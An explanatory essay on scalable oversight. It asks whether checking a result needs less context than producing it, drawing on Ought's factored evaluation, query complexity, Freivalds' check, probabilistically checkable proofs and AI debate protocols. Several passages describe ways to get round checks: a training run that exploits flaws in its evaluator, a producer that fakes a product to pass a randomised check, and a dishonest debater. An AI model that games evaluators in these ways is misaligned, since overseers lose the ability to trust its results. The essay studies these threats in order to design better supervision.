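# Whether Checking a Subtask Result Needs Less Context Than Producing It

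## Producing and checking with limited context

When people divide a large piece of work into parts, someone has to judge each part, often having seen far less than the person who did it. For example, a law partner signs off on an associate's memo, or a programmer approves a colleague's change to a shared program. Researchers who study how to supervise AI systems have proposed a similar arrangement, in which an AI system does a large task with all the information it needs, and a person or a smaller, more trusted model judges the result piece by piece from short excerpts. The proposal depends on judging a piece taking less information than producing it. This is sometimes true, but in other cases the judge needs information that the excerpts leave out.

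*Context* is the information a person or model has while doing a task. The *producer* makes a result, usually with broad context, and the *checker* judges it.

Suppose a producer reads all of a 300-page supply contract and reports whether the supplier may end it without notice. If the report is "yes, clause 41", a checker can read that clause to see whether it grants the right. But a later amendment may cancel clause 41, and a checker who has only that clause will then pass a wrong report with no sign of the error. If the report is "no", a clause granting the right could still be on any page, so a checker who wants to be sure seems to need the whole contract.

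The "yes" takes little reading to check because the producer has already picked one clause out of 300 pages. This is *selection*, in which a party with broad context chooses what to show the checker. The checker has to trust that the producer looked for amendments and would mention one.

### Context, skill and effort

People who call checking easier than doing often mean that it takes less skill or effort, not less context. Skill is what a person or model can do with information once they have it, and effort is the time or computation they spend. *What we do and why* (2019), by the non-profit research group Ought, uses Sudoku as its example of a task where evaluating a solution is easier than finding one. Checking a Sudoku takes less effort and less skill. A hard puzzle can take an hour to solve, while a child who could never solve it can check the filled grid in a few minutes. But the check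 saves no context, because the checker has to look at all 81 filled cells, which is more than the solver was given.

Film critics can judge camera work without a camera operator's skill. *Can You Judge without Doing?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, includes this example and distinguishes work whose quality is fully visible in the finished product from work whose quality also depends on how it was made. For the first kind, the paper proposes training evaluators through simulation, which adds skill, and for the second it proposes documenting the process, which adds context.

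The same distinction affects what experiments can show. An experimenter can put a checker at a disadvantage by hiding a text from someone as able as the producer, or by choosing a less able checker. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) keeps the AI debaters fixed and varies the judge, on the view that the gap between them should ideally span several capabilities, not just information. That seems right for predicting how people will cope with much more capable AI systems. Hiding the text is a cruder design, but it tests the need for context more cleanly. If an able checker does well without the text, the text was not necessary, though a less able checker might not do as well.

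Context can be measured by how much must be read in total or by how much a single checker must hold in view at once, and a procedure can reduce one without changing the other. Checking a Sudoku solution requires reading all 81 cells, but each rule applies to one row, column or box, so 27 people could each check nine cells without talking to each other. Checking the "no" on the contract might work similarly, with 300 checkers each reading one page to see whether it lets the supplier leave without notice.

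This works as long as the right is stated in full on one page. Suppose instead that clause 41 allows the supplier to end the contract "after the period in Schedule C", and Schedule C, 200 pages on, sets the period at zero days. All 300 checkers can then answer correctly about their own pages, and the report will still be wrong. To catch the error, someone has to know which two pages to look at and see them together.

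### From splitting the work to splitting the judgment

*Factored cognition* means doing complex thinking as many small pieces of work, each done by someone with little context. The term comes from Ought. In the second half of 2018, Ought was looking for pieces that people could supervise without knowing the big picture (Ought, 2018). Ought's *Factored Cognition* illustrates the idea with a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes to answer a question and can hand up to 100 tasks to very fast copies of yourself, each of whom also has 15 minutes. Each copy then gets 100 assistants of its own, and so on, and the question is what would still be out of reach.

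Interest in this came from iterated amplification, a training scheme associated with the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Many copies of a model work on a question together, a new model learns to do alone what the group did, and copies of the new model form the next group. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* describes the scheme as a way to specify behaviour too complicated for people to demonstrate or score directly, by showing how to break a task into simpler ones. The scheme has a problem if most thinking is hard to break up in this way.

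Ought began with *factored generation*, in which participants produced an answer by splitting a task, delegating the parts and assembling the results. For example, a participant might get a sentence and have to list its nouns. In March 2019 the group switched to *factored evaluation*, in which participants split up the task of judging an answer, whatever process produced it. A participant might then get two lists of a sentence's nouns and have to pick the better one.

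The main attraction was that the answer could come from anywhere. If human experts or end-to-end trained models can already give good answers, Ought argued, there is no reason to rebuild their abilities out of 15-minute pieces, provided that someone can split up the evaluation. The shift also had a practical motive, because tasks of any interesting complexity had needed enormous trees of subtasks. The researchers could trim a tree by letting an expert answer for a whole branch, and could then let an adversary choose which branch to expand, in the hope of exposing a failure. These changes already brought the method close to evaluation.

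Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's founder, explained the method in a 2019 talk using the example of Project Habakkuk, a British wartime plan for an aircraft carrier made of ice and wood pulp. Two experts have read an article about the plan, but the checker has not. Asked whether the plan could have worked, one expert says no, because the approach had fundamental problems, and the other says yes, if military commanders had not opposed it. Both answers sound plausible, so the checker asks for the best argument on one side and learns that a television programme built a boat from the material. The strength of that argument depends on whether the builders thought the method would work at full size, and the experts supply different quotations from the article on this point. In one of them, the builders doubt that anyone could make an aircraft carrier that way. At this last step, the checker can read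 the two quotations and choose between them.

One of the experts is trying to mislead, and the checker relies on both for quotations. The quotations are therefore still selective, but two parties with opposed aims now select them.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, described how switching from factored generation to factored evaluation would change training. Under factored generation, the natural method is imitation, which trains a model to give the same answers as the group of small-context workers. Under factored evaluation, the group only scores the model's answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. William_S (2019) wrote out the update in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*. Each step samples an answer $X$ to question $Y$ from the current model, has the group score $X$, and moves the model's parameters along $\nabla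 \log p(X)$, the direction that makes $X$ more probable, by an amount proportional to the score.

This is related to another of Ought's reasons for the switch. A model that cannot copy a demonstration exactly needs a measure of how bad its different answer is, and a score provides one while a demonstration only shows a good answer. Shah also saw a drawback, which is that evaluation trains a model to judge, so either something else has to do the task or the same model has to learn both. And if a task splits up neatly but its evaluation does not, generation is probably the better choice. The contract may be partly like that, because extracting every termination clause page by page is straightforward, whereas judging a "no" requires checking what everyone missed.

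Another worry about training on a score, which Wei Dai raised in reply to William_S, is that a long enough training run will eventually try an answer that exploits a flaw in the evaluator, receive a high score for it, and make that answer more common. William_S agreed, and thought imitation had the same problem if the demonstrators search for the highest-scoring answer. This raises the standard a checker has to meet. One *false accept* (a wrong result that passes the check) in ten thousand might be tolerable when the producer is trying to be right, but much less so when training rewards whatever passes.

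In Ought's experiments on music reviews, a checker could read at most 650 characters, never the whole review, and could ask up to six questions of two experts who had read it. When the experts gave conflicting answers to a question, a new checker judged those answers under the same rules. Ought reported in October 2019 that it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably. One tree of questions ran for more than two months and took 42 subquestions and 195 assignments, shared among 22 participants, without reaching a verdict on the original question. Ought called this an extreme case, but it shows that the total work can be very large even when each checker sees very little. In the last experiment, each judge saw a single step of an argument but not the film review it was about. Ought ended these experiments at the end of 2019.

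### Production that needs little context

So far, only the producer has had the 300 pages. Some results can be produced with much less context, so a checker can't save as much.

In an early test with language models, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues had a model of the Claude 1.3 generation answer 1,200 multiple-choice questions (*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, 2023). Asked whether Scooby-Doo would fit in a kangaroo's pouch, for example, the model listed sub-questions (what sort of dog is he, how big is that breed, how big is a pouch), answered each one in a fresh context that did not contain the original question, and then combined the answers. Its accuracy was 81.8 percent, compared with 86.0 percent when it used the usual method of reasoning step by step in one context.

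A version that used the same format of sub-questions and answers but kept everything in one context scored 85.6 percent, so most of the loss seems to come from separating the contexts and very little from the format. In the transcripts, the model sometimes wrote a sub-question that nobody could answer without the surrounding context, got no useful reply, and asked it again, which may explain why the separation lowered the score.

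Separating the contexts also helped when the user's message suggested a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by only 9.2 points, compared with 21.3 for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The sub-questions mostly did not include the hint, though the context for the final step still did. A checker with little context might benefit in the same way, since its excerpt may not include whatever misled the producer.

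In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took the splitting much further and still solved the task without error. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has $2^{20}-1$ moves, a little over a million. Each call to a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, covered a single move. The prompt contained the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the new position, which went into the next prompt.

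Nobody checked the moves separately. Instead the system sampled answers for each step until one of them led every other by $k$ votes, with $k=3$. If a single attempt is right with probability $p$, and all the wrong attempts agree with one another (the worst case), the right answer wins the vote with probability

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}.$$

Short responses had an error rate of roughly one in a thousand. At that rate, a single run through the puzzle would make its first error after about a thousand moves on average. With the vote, the formula gives an error rate of about one in a billion per move, or about a one-in-a-thousand chance of any error in the whole solution, and the run finished without an error.

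The formula assumes that errors on repeated attempts are independent, but they were not entirely independent. Some moves repeatedly caused the same trouble, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The system discarded responses that were too long or badly formatted, and Meyerson and colleagues found that this reduced the number of moves where the first two votes were both wrong.

To tell whether a move is the right one, a separate checker here would have needed the strategy, the position and the last move. That is everything the producer had, so checking would not have saved any context. A check can save a lot of context only when production needed a lot, as with the contract.

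The puzzle allows such small steps because the position of the disks captures everything that matters about the earlier moves. A contract has no such summary, because a reader on page 40 cannot know which definition will matter on page 280. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy from the start, and they leave open whether some important problems cannot be split this way.

When people supervise AI work through short tasks, the remedy for reviewers' mistakes depends on whether the reviewers lack skill, care or information. Suppose an AI system has read the contract, and a reviewer gets two minutes, the report and clause 41. If reviewers pass wrong reports because they misread legal English, training will help. If they are careless, it will help to have several people do the same subtask and vote, as Ought was planning to do for that reason. But if the amendment is missing from the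 task, neither will help. Voting worked in the Towers of Hanoi because every voter had all the information needed for the move. Ten careful lawyers who see only clause 41 of the contract will all pass the same wrong report, and their agreement will make it look more reliable than it is.

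## How much of the input a proof of the answer must show

The ten lawyers fail because clause 41 does not settle the question, however carefully they read it. *Query complexity*, a branch of theoretical computer science, measures exactly how much of an input is needed to settle a question. Researchers in this field count only how much of the input is read and put no limit on thinking, so their measures concern context alone, not skill or effort.

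The input is a string of $n$ bits, and the question is a function $f$ that maps each string to 1 for yes or 0 for no. A producer who starts with no knowledge of the input reads one bit at a time, choosing each position based on the bits read so far. $D(f)$ is the number of bits that the best such strategy reads on its worst input. Buhrman and de Wolf (2002), in *Complexity Measures and Decision Tree Complexity*, call it the decision tree complexity of $f$, because one can draw a strategy as a tree that branches at every bit read.

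A *certificate* is a part of the input that proves the answer, because every string with the same bits in those positions has the same answer. $C_1(f)$ is the smallest number of bits that is always enough to prove a yes when the best positions are chosen for each input. $C_0(f)$ is the corresponding number for a no.

Selection can save the difference between $D$ and these two numbers. Here the checker doesn't need to trust whoever chose the positions, because every input that contains the certificate has the same answer. Clause 41 is not a certificate as long as an amendment elsewhere could cancel it. The checker must still know the question and be sure that the bits it is shown come from the input.

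### Questions with short and long certificates

Suppose the task is to decide whether any of $n$ bits is a 1. A single 1 proves a yes, so $C_1=1$. Proving a no takes all $n$ bits, since any unread bit could be a 1. Producing the answer also takes $n$ reads in the worst case. Arora and Barak (2006), in *Decision Trees*, show this with an adversary who chooses each bit as the producer reads it. The adversary answers 0 to the first $n-1$ reads, so the answer still depends on the last bit. Checking therefore takes one read instead of $n$ when the answer is yes, but saves nothing when it is no.

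A checker can confirm a "no" by reading less of the input if it settles for a weaker claim. Suppose it needs to know only that fewer than 100 of 10,000 bits are 1s, rather than that there are no 1s at all. If there are 100 or more, a random sample of 460 bits will include at least one of them about 99% of the time. But if there is only a single 1, the sample will miss it about 95% of the time. Sampling therefore works for common faults but will usually miss a single one, such as a cancelled clause that makes a report on a contract wrong.

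Arora and Barak also work out the case of a network. Suppose the question is whether a passenger can get from any of 100 airports to any other, changing planes if necessary. The input has one bit for each of the 4,950 pairs of airports, which is 1 if a direct flight links them, and a producer may have to look at every pair. A yes can be proved with just 99 flights that connect all the airports. To prove a no, the producer has to show that no flight links one group of airports to the rest. If one airport is cut off, the proof must show 99 pairs, but if the network falls into two well-connected halves, it must show $50 \times 50 = 2{,}500$.

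Sometimes both answers have short certificates. Suppose 100 offices have 100 people each, and the input has one bit per person, 10,000 in all, which is 1 if that person is a trained first-aider. The question is whether every office has at least one first-aider (an AND of 100 ORs). One first-aider's bit from each office proves a yes, and all the bits for one office without a first-aider prove a no, so 100 bits are enough for either answer.

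A producer may still have to read all 10,000. The adversary can answer 0 to the first 99 reads in an office and 1 to the hundredth, so the producer cannot be sure about any office until it has read the whole list. In the last office, the final bit decides the answer for the whole company. This is close to the best case for a checker with little context. One percent of the input is enough to check the result, whichever it is, even though producing it can require all of the input.

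Parity, the question whether the number of 1s is odd, is at the other extreme. Changing any one bit changes the answer, whatever the other bits are. Kopparty, Cai and Langley (2020), in *Boolean Function Complexity Measures*, show that a certificate must contain every position where a change would flip the answer, and for parity that is all of them. So $C_0=C_1=D=n$, and selection does not reduce how much the checker must read. A ledger whose entries must add up to a stated total is similar, because a checker who skips one entry cannot know that the total is right.

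As with the Sudoku grid, several people can share the reading, but together they still read everything. To reduce the total, the checker needs a different kind of help, such as an opponent who disputes one step of the count. With such an opponent, the reading falls to roughly the logarithm of $n$ (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026, *Debate is efficient with your time*).

### Why both answers cannot be very cheap to prove

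In the first-aid example, the two certificate sizes multiply to exactly the 10,000 bits that production needs. They could not have been smaller, because for every such question

$$D(f)\le C_0(f)\cdot C_1(f).$$

The proof starts from the fact that every yes certificate clashes with every no certificate, meaning that they have different bits in at least one position they share. Otherwise a string could contain both, and its answer would have to be both yes and no. In the example, a list of one first-aider per office clashes with a list of 100 untrained people in a single office, because one of those 100 people is on both lists.

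Arora and Barak turn this into a reading strategy for a producer who knows $f$ but not the input. In each round, the producer picks any no certificate that fits the bits read so far and reads the rest of its positions, at most $C_0$ of them. If they all match, the answer is no. If they don't, the producer has still read at least one new position of every yes certificate that remains possible. Each of those certificates conflicts with the chosen no certificate at some position, and that position was unread before the round because both certificates fitted everything already read. A yes certificate has at most $C_1$ positions, so after $C_1$ rounds the producer has read every position of any yes certificate that is still possible. If any such certificate remains, it matches the input and the answer is yes. Otherwise the answer is no.

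If short excerpts can prove either answer, someone with no help can also find the answer with fairly little reading. Kopparty and colleagues call this a "P = NP ∩ co-NP" type of result.

The inequality also limits how much a checker can save. If producing the answer requires reading all $n$ bits, then $C_0\cdot C_1$ is at least $n$, so at least one of the two is $\sqrt n$ or more. For an input of a million bits, proving at least one of the two answers sometimes takes at least a thousand bits. If one certificate is smaller than $\sqrt n$, the other must be larger. For example, if ten bits are always enough to prove a yes, then proving a no sometimes takes at least 100,000.

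Needing only a thousand bits out of a million would still save a checker a lot of reading. But the square root is only a lower limit, and the argument doesn't show that proofs are typically that short. For parity, a proof of either answer must show all million bits.

The inequality also assumes that every string is a possible input, and it can fail when background knowledge rules some strings out. Suppose everyone knows that exactly one of a million bits is a 1, and the question is whether it lies in the first half. Pointing at the 1 proves either answer with a single bit, while a producer without help may have to read half a million. The proof of the inequality fails here because a string containing certificates for both answers would have two 1s, which cannot occur.

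This may be how short excerpts often convince people in practice. A lawyer who knows that a company puts all its termination rights in one schedule can verify that a contract lacks a particular termination right by reading that schedule. The lawyer can read less because they already know the rule, and someone who had to check that this contract follows it would have to read the whole document.

### Less work for the checker, but no less reading

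Query complexity doesn't measure effort. A well-known check on the product of two matrices, which are tables of numbers, saves a lot of effort but no reading. To get one entry of the product $AB$ of two $n\times n$ matrices, one multiplies a row of $A$ by a column of $B$, term by term, and adds the results. Doing this for all $n^2$ entries takes $n^3$ multiplications, or a billion when $n$ is 1,000.

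Suppose a producer hands over an $n \times n$ matrix $C$ and reports that it equals $AB$. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check this without redoing the multiplication. The checker picks a random list $v$ of $n$ zeros and ones, computes $Bv$, multiplies the result by $A$, and compares the outcome with $Cv$. This requires multiplying a matrix by a list three times (*A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing*, 2025), and each multiplication takes about $n^2$ steps. For $n = 1000$, the check takes about three million steps, compared with a billion for redoing the matrix multiplication.

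If $C$ is right, the two lists always agree. If it is wrong, they differ with probability at least one half, the figure in *On Nondeterministic Derandomization of Freivalds' Algorithm* (2018). To see why, take a row in which $C$ differs from $AB$, and call the differences $d_1,\dots,d_n$. At least one of them, say $d_j$, is not zero. The check overlooks this row only if

$$d_1v_1+d_2v_2+\dots+d_nv_n=0.$$

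Switching $v_j$ from 0 to 1 changes the sum by $d_j$, whatever the other entries of $v$ are, so at most one of the two values can make the sum zero. Repeating the check with 20 fresh lists brings the chance of accepting a wrong answer below one in a million.

The producer must not know $v$ in advance. Otherwise it could supply a wrong $C$ that agrees with $AB$ on $v$, and training that rewards whatever passes would encourage this. The randomness also seems hard to remove. Researchers had long looked for an equally fast check that uses no randomness, and *Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory* (2023) still treats this as an open goal. *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products* (Gasieniec et al., 2016) gives such a check for the special case in which at most one entry of $C$ is wrong.

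The effort the check saves depends on how fast matrices can be multiplied. Until November 2026, nobody could prove that it saved more than a constant factor over the best possible multiplication method. The fastest known methods before that autumn took about $n^{2.37}$ steps, but many researchers expected that something close to $n^2$ was possible, in which case multiplying the matrices would have taken hardly more steps than checking the product.

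OpenAI then released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, so matrix multiplication can be done in about $n^{2.25}$ steps but no fewer. According to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026), the proof also shows that each fixed size requires at least $n^{9/4}/2$ multiplications or divisions, even if additions are not counted. The faster method had come out in October. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) turned it into an explicit algorithm, and *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) extended it from the complex numbers to every field (a number system with the usual four operations).

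So checking a matrix product is easier than producing one, but the guaranteed advantage grows only as $n^{1/4}$, which is a factor of 10 when $n$ is 10,000, ignoring constant factors. Compared with the ordinary $n^3$ method, the advantage grows as $n$.

A checker using Freivalds' method still has to read every entry of $A$, $B$ and the claimed product $C$. A check that must catch every error cannot skip any part of $C$, because changing a single entry makes a correct product wrong. A proof that $C$ is wrong needs only one incorrect entry, along with the row of $A$ and the column of $B$ used to compute it. That is $2n+1$ numbers, or 2,001 out of three million when $n$ is 1,000. Freivalds' check is therefore useful to someone who has the whole input but little computing power, and not to a reviewer who sees only excerpts.

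### Reading everything once and keeping little

Freivalds' check does reduce how much the checker must store at once. If the entries of $B$ arrive one at a time, followed by those of $A$ and then those of $C$, the checker can update running totals and discard each entry. When $n$ is 1,000, the checker reads three million entries but stores only about 3,000 numbers at a time.

Chakrabarti, Cormode and colleagues (2013) study this situation in general in *Annotations in Data Streams*. A checker reads a long stream of data once, in the order it arrives, with far too little memory to store it. A *prover*, who has seen the whole stream and has plenty of memory, adds messages to help. The prover may be mistaken or lying, so honest help should nearly always lead the checker to the right answer, and false help should hardly ever lead it to a wrong one. The motivating case is a business that stores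 records of billions of transactions with a cloud provider and later wants answers it can rely on.

A prover's help can reduce how much a checker must store. Suppose a million records go past, and only afterwards does someone ask what record number 345,678 was. A checker working alone would have had to store them all, but one with a prover's help can divide the stream into 1,000 blocks of 1,000 records and keep only a *fingerprint* of each block. A fingerprint is a short number computed from the block and a secret random number so that two different blocks almost never have the same one. When the question comes, the prover sends the relevant block again. The checker recomputes the block's fingerprint and, if it matches the stored one, reads off the record.

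This takes memory for 1,000 fingerprints and a message of 1,000 records. With blocks of 10,000 records, it would take memory for only 100 fingerprints but a message of 10,000 records, so the product of the two would still be a million.

For some questions, no scheme can do much better. Chakrabarti, Cormode and colleagues (2013), in *Annotations for Sparse Data Streams*, consider a stream with $m$ different items in it, after which someone asks how often a particular item occurred. They give a scheme for every combination in which

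$$\text{length of help}\times\text{memory}\ge m,$$

leaving out logarithmic factors, and prove that a smaller product is not enough. So either the help or the memory must be at least about $\sqrt m$. This is the same square root as for certificates, though it comes from a different argument and limits a different resource.

Their schemes for other questions need more memory or longer messages from the prover. To check that two lists of $m$ items have no item in common, a checker with memory $s$ needs a message of length about $m/\sqrt s$, again ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million items, a checker with memory 10,000 needs a message of length about 10,000, and one with memory 100 needs a message of length about 100,000. Both memory and message length can fall exponentially if the checker and the prover send messages back and forth, a result that Chakrabarti and colleagues credit to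 Cormode, Thaler and Yi.

The prover can send its help after the checker has read the input. In *Semi-Streaming Algorithms for Annotated Graph Streams* (2014), all of the help comes at the end of the stream, so the prover could send it as a single email attachment.

A question that needs a long certificate can be easy for a checker with little memory, and one with a short certificate can be hard. Parity has no certificate shorter than the input, yet a checker can compute it with one bit of memory by flipping that bit at every 1. If a list contains the same item twice, those two entries are a short certificate. But a checker with little memory that isn't shown which entries match may miss the repetition, because any item might reappear much later and the checker can't remember them all.

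Reviewers who see only excerpts have not read the whole input, but a simple program could read it and compute fingerprints, since that takes no understanding. Reviewers could then check that the excerpts really come from the input, which the theory of certificates takes for granted. With fingerprints of every page of a contract, a checker could be sure that nobody had altered clause 41, but the fingerprints would not reveal whether clause 41 was the right excerpt to show.

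### Proofs rewritten for spot checks

Spot checks do badly on ordinary proofs for the same reason they do badly on a string with a single 1. A false proof may have only one bad line, and a checker who reads a few lines at random will probably miss it. A *probabilistically checkable proof* is written in a format that spreads any such fault over a large part of the text.

The main result about probabilistically checkable proofs is the PCP theorem of 1992, by Sanjeev Arora and several colleagues. It applies to any proof that a computer could check line by line in a reasonable time. The prover can rewrite such a proof in a longer form, and the checker then reads only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. The checker always accepts the rewritten form of a correct proof. If the claim is false, the checker rejects at least half the time, whatever text the prover supplies,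 and repeating the check can make the chance of accepting a false claim as small as anyone wants.

In the original construction, the prover treats the steps of the proof as values of a polynomial and writes out the polynomial's values at many more points. Two different polynomials of low degree differ at most of these points, so changing one step means changing most of the text. Further tests, also on a few bits each, detect text that does not come from a polynomial.

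The producer has to do the rewriting, because rewriting requires the entire proof, with every step in a formal language. That is possible for mathematics and computer programs. But a report that a supplier may not end a contract without notice depends on how people read legal English, so there is no formal proof to rewrite.

A more important limitation for context is that the theorem restricts only how much of the *proof* the checker reads. The checker still has the whole claim, and if the claim is about a 300-page document, that includes the document.

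Suppose the checker may also only sample the document. Let the document be a string of 10,000 bits, let the claim be that the number of 1s is odd, and let the producer supply a proof of any length and format that the checker always accepts when the claim is true. If one bit of the string then changes and the proof stays the same, the claim becomes false. The checker must reject it at least half the time but can notice the change only by reading that bit, so it must have at least a 50% chance of reading it. The same is true of each of the 10,000 bits, so the checker reads at least 5,000 of them on average. Fractional block sensitivity is a measure of this kind for other questions, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) applies it to arguments between AI systems.

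The checker can get around this if someone also encodes the document with an error-correcting code, in which changing one bit of the original changes a large share of the coded version. A few random samples are then likely to reveal the change. But a dishonest producer could encode a different document, so the encoding has to come from a person or program that the checker trusts and that must have read the whole original.

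## Debate: an opponent picks the step to be checked

*Debate* is a procedure in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a checker with less information, called the judge, decides who wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. For example, to prove that a million bits contain an odd number of 1s, a single honest helper has to show the judge all of them, but if a second helper wants the first to fail, the judge needs to read only a couple of dozen bits.

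Both systems see the question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. This works only if lying is harder in this game than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. Where it holds, honesty is the best way to win, so systems that train by debating copies of themselves should learn to be honest.

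### From the whole argument to one claim

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two systems debating where a judge should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer. The first system then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt sure after each statement, only to change their mind after the next, so the debate ends only when one side has no reply that it expects to make a difference.

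The full case for either place would cover beaches, temperatures, other destinations and the replies to every point. The judge hears only one line of it, but both sides have reason to steer that line towards the other's weakest point. Irving and colleagues argue that if both sides are strong players, the result is evidence about the whole tree of arguments. They compare the judge to an amateur who can't evaluate the moves of two Go professionals but can guess from the result of one game which of them is better.

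An opponent helps most when the claim is that something is absent. In the company with 100 offices of 100 people each, suppose the question is whether every office has a trained first-aider. Without an opponent, a proof of either answer takes 100 bits. In a debate, the side arguing for "no" has to name an office without a first-aider. The judge would need all 100 bits for that office to confirm this alone, but the other side must now name someone there who is trained, and the judge looks up only that person. The other side can give a correct name only if the office has a first-aider, so the lookup shows who is right about that office. Naming the office takes seven bits and naming the person takes seven more, so the judge reads 15 bits, only one of which comes from the input.

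Debate works the same way for checking a report that a contract gives the supplier no right to leave without notice. The checker can ask an opponent who has read all 300 pages, and who gains by proving the report wrong, to show a clause that grants the right. The checker then judges whether that clause does so. If the opponent shows clause 41, the producer can respond with the amendment that cancels it, and the opponent with anything that restores it. If the opponent shows nothing, the checker accepts the report without having read any of the contract. The checker is then inferring from the opponent's silence that no such clause exists, which is only as reliable as the opponent's reading and motives.

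Irving and colleagues also treat silence as an admission in a game about photographs. Two debaters see a picture of a cat or a dog, and the judge does not. Each debater may reveal one pixel during the whole game, which by itself tells the judge almost nothing. But the debaters can also describe other pixels in words. An opponent who knows that a description is false can win by revealing that pixel, so letting the description stand in effect admits that it is true. This works only if the judge can see real evidence, so nobody must be able to fake the revealed pixel. Two debaters could not usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads, for example, if the judge never saw the coin.

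Debaters can narrow down a long calculation by repeatedly cutting it in half. Suppose Alice reports how many primes there are below a billion. She also gives a count for each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, picks a wrong one. Alice then splits that half, and they repeat the process. After 30 rounds the range contains a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. In total, the judge does 30 additions and one primality test.

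Irving and colleagues show how far this can go by replacing the judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Given one statement from one helper, the program can settle the questions in the class NP, whose "yes" answers have short proofs. Each further reply lets it settle harder questions. With a polynomial number of turns, debate can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly.

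### Reading 23 bits to check a million steps

The PSPACE result limits the judge's running time, but the judge may still have to read the entire debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define *debate query complexity* as the fewest bits the judge can read, counting both the input and the debate, such that the honest side can always win.

Their protocol applies to any calculation that can be written as a circuit, a network of gates that each turn two bits into one by a fixed rule, such as "give 1 if both are 1". Alice argues that the final output is 0 and writes down a value for every gate. Bob reads them all, then either accepts them or points to one gate whose value, he says, does not follow from its two inputs. The judge reads which gate Bob chose, Alice's value for that gate and its two input values, and then applies the rule. Bob wins if Alice's value breaks the rule, or if he chose the output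 gate and Alice wrote a 1 there. Otherwise, Alice wins.

Naming one gate takes $\log_2(\text{size})$ bits, where the size is the number of gates, so the judge reads at most

$$\log_2(\text{size})+3$$

bits. For a million gates, that is 20 bits for Bob's choice and three for the values, or 23 in total.

To see why this is enough, suppose the true output is 1 but Alice has written 0. Then there must be a first gate, counting from the input, where her value is wrong. The values going into that gate are right, so her value breaks the rule, and Bob can point at it. If the true output is 0, Alice can write the true value everywhere, and Bob will have nothing to point at.

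The judge does not learn whether the gate's two input bits are correct. Bob has not disputed them, so the judge only has to decide whether the output bit follows from them, which is why the check needs so little context.

The saving is especially large for parity. Each gate takes the previous gate's value and the next input bit, and records whether the number of 1s so far is odd. A million bits need 999,999 such gates. If the total is odd and Alice says it is even, her record must contain an error, perhaps at bit 600,000, and Bob points to it. The judge sees that her previous entry was "odd", that the next bit is a 1, and that her new entry is still "odd", when another 1 should have made it even. The judge has read 23 bits, only one of them from the input, while the smallest certificate for the same answer is all million input bits.

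A written proof cannot replace Bob here, whatever format Alice chooses. If one bit of the input changes and the proof stays the same, a judge working alone can notice only by reading that bit, which means reading half the input on average, whereas Bob has seen the change and can point the judge to it.

No judge can do much better than this. A judge who reads $\ell$ bits, choosing each one based on the bits already read, has fewer than $2^\ell$ places where they might look. If the answer depends on all $n$ input bits, each of them must be among these places, because otherwise changing a bit the judge never looks at could change the right answer without changing the verdict. So the judge must read at least $\log_2 n$ bits, which is 20 for a million-bit input. Even a judge who chooses places at random and may be wrong a third of the time needs at least $\log_2 n-3$ bits.

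Brown-Cohen and colleagues' main theorem is that debates in which the judge reads only a fixed multiple of $\log n$ bits can settle exactly the questions in the class PSPACE/poly. These are the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory and a crib sheet of polynomial length, which may depend on the input's length $n$ but not on the input itself. So if a debate can settle a question with a polynomial-time judge, it can also do so with a judge who reads very little.

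The proof applies the protocol to the judge's own reasoning. Alice and Bob first hold an ordinary debate, which might take a long time to evaluate. Alice then writes out, gate by gate, the calculation the judge would use to reach a verdict, and Bob picks one gate. The judge checks only that gate.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that for an input of a million bits, the judge reads around 20 bits, however complex the problem is. That is about right for parity, but the theorem allows a multiple of $\log n$. If evaluating the debate takes $n^2$ gates, which is a trillion here, the bound is 43 bits, which is still very few. It may be hard to find problems that need much more, because a proof that some problem in NP requires even $\log_2 n+6$ bits would improve on the best lower bounds on circuit size known when the paper appeared.

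### What the protocol assumes

The judge can read so little because other parties have the rest of the context. The judge must still know the rule for whichever gate is disputed. For parity, one sentence gives the rule for every gate, but describing a circuit of a million gates with no regular pattern would take about 40 million bits, since each gate needs two 20-bit references to show where its inputs come from. The judge needs only the disputed gate's entry from that description, but must be able to trust it.

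The judge must also be able to look up any bit of the input and any value Alice wrote, and be sure they are genuine. Alice has to write all her values before Bob points at one, because if she could fill them in afterwards, she could make any three fit together.

Bob needs the most context because he has to read the whole input and all of Alice's million values. The total amount of reading has not fallen, and Bob now does most of it. He must also want to expose the fault and be able to find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power, and leave open how much a judge must read when the debaters have less. With limited debaters, a dishonest one may be able to make an argument whose fault neither side can find.

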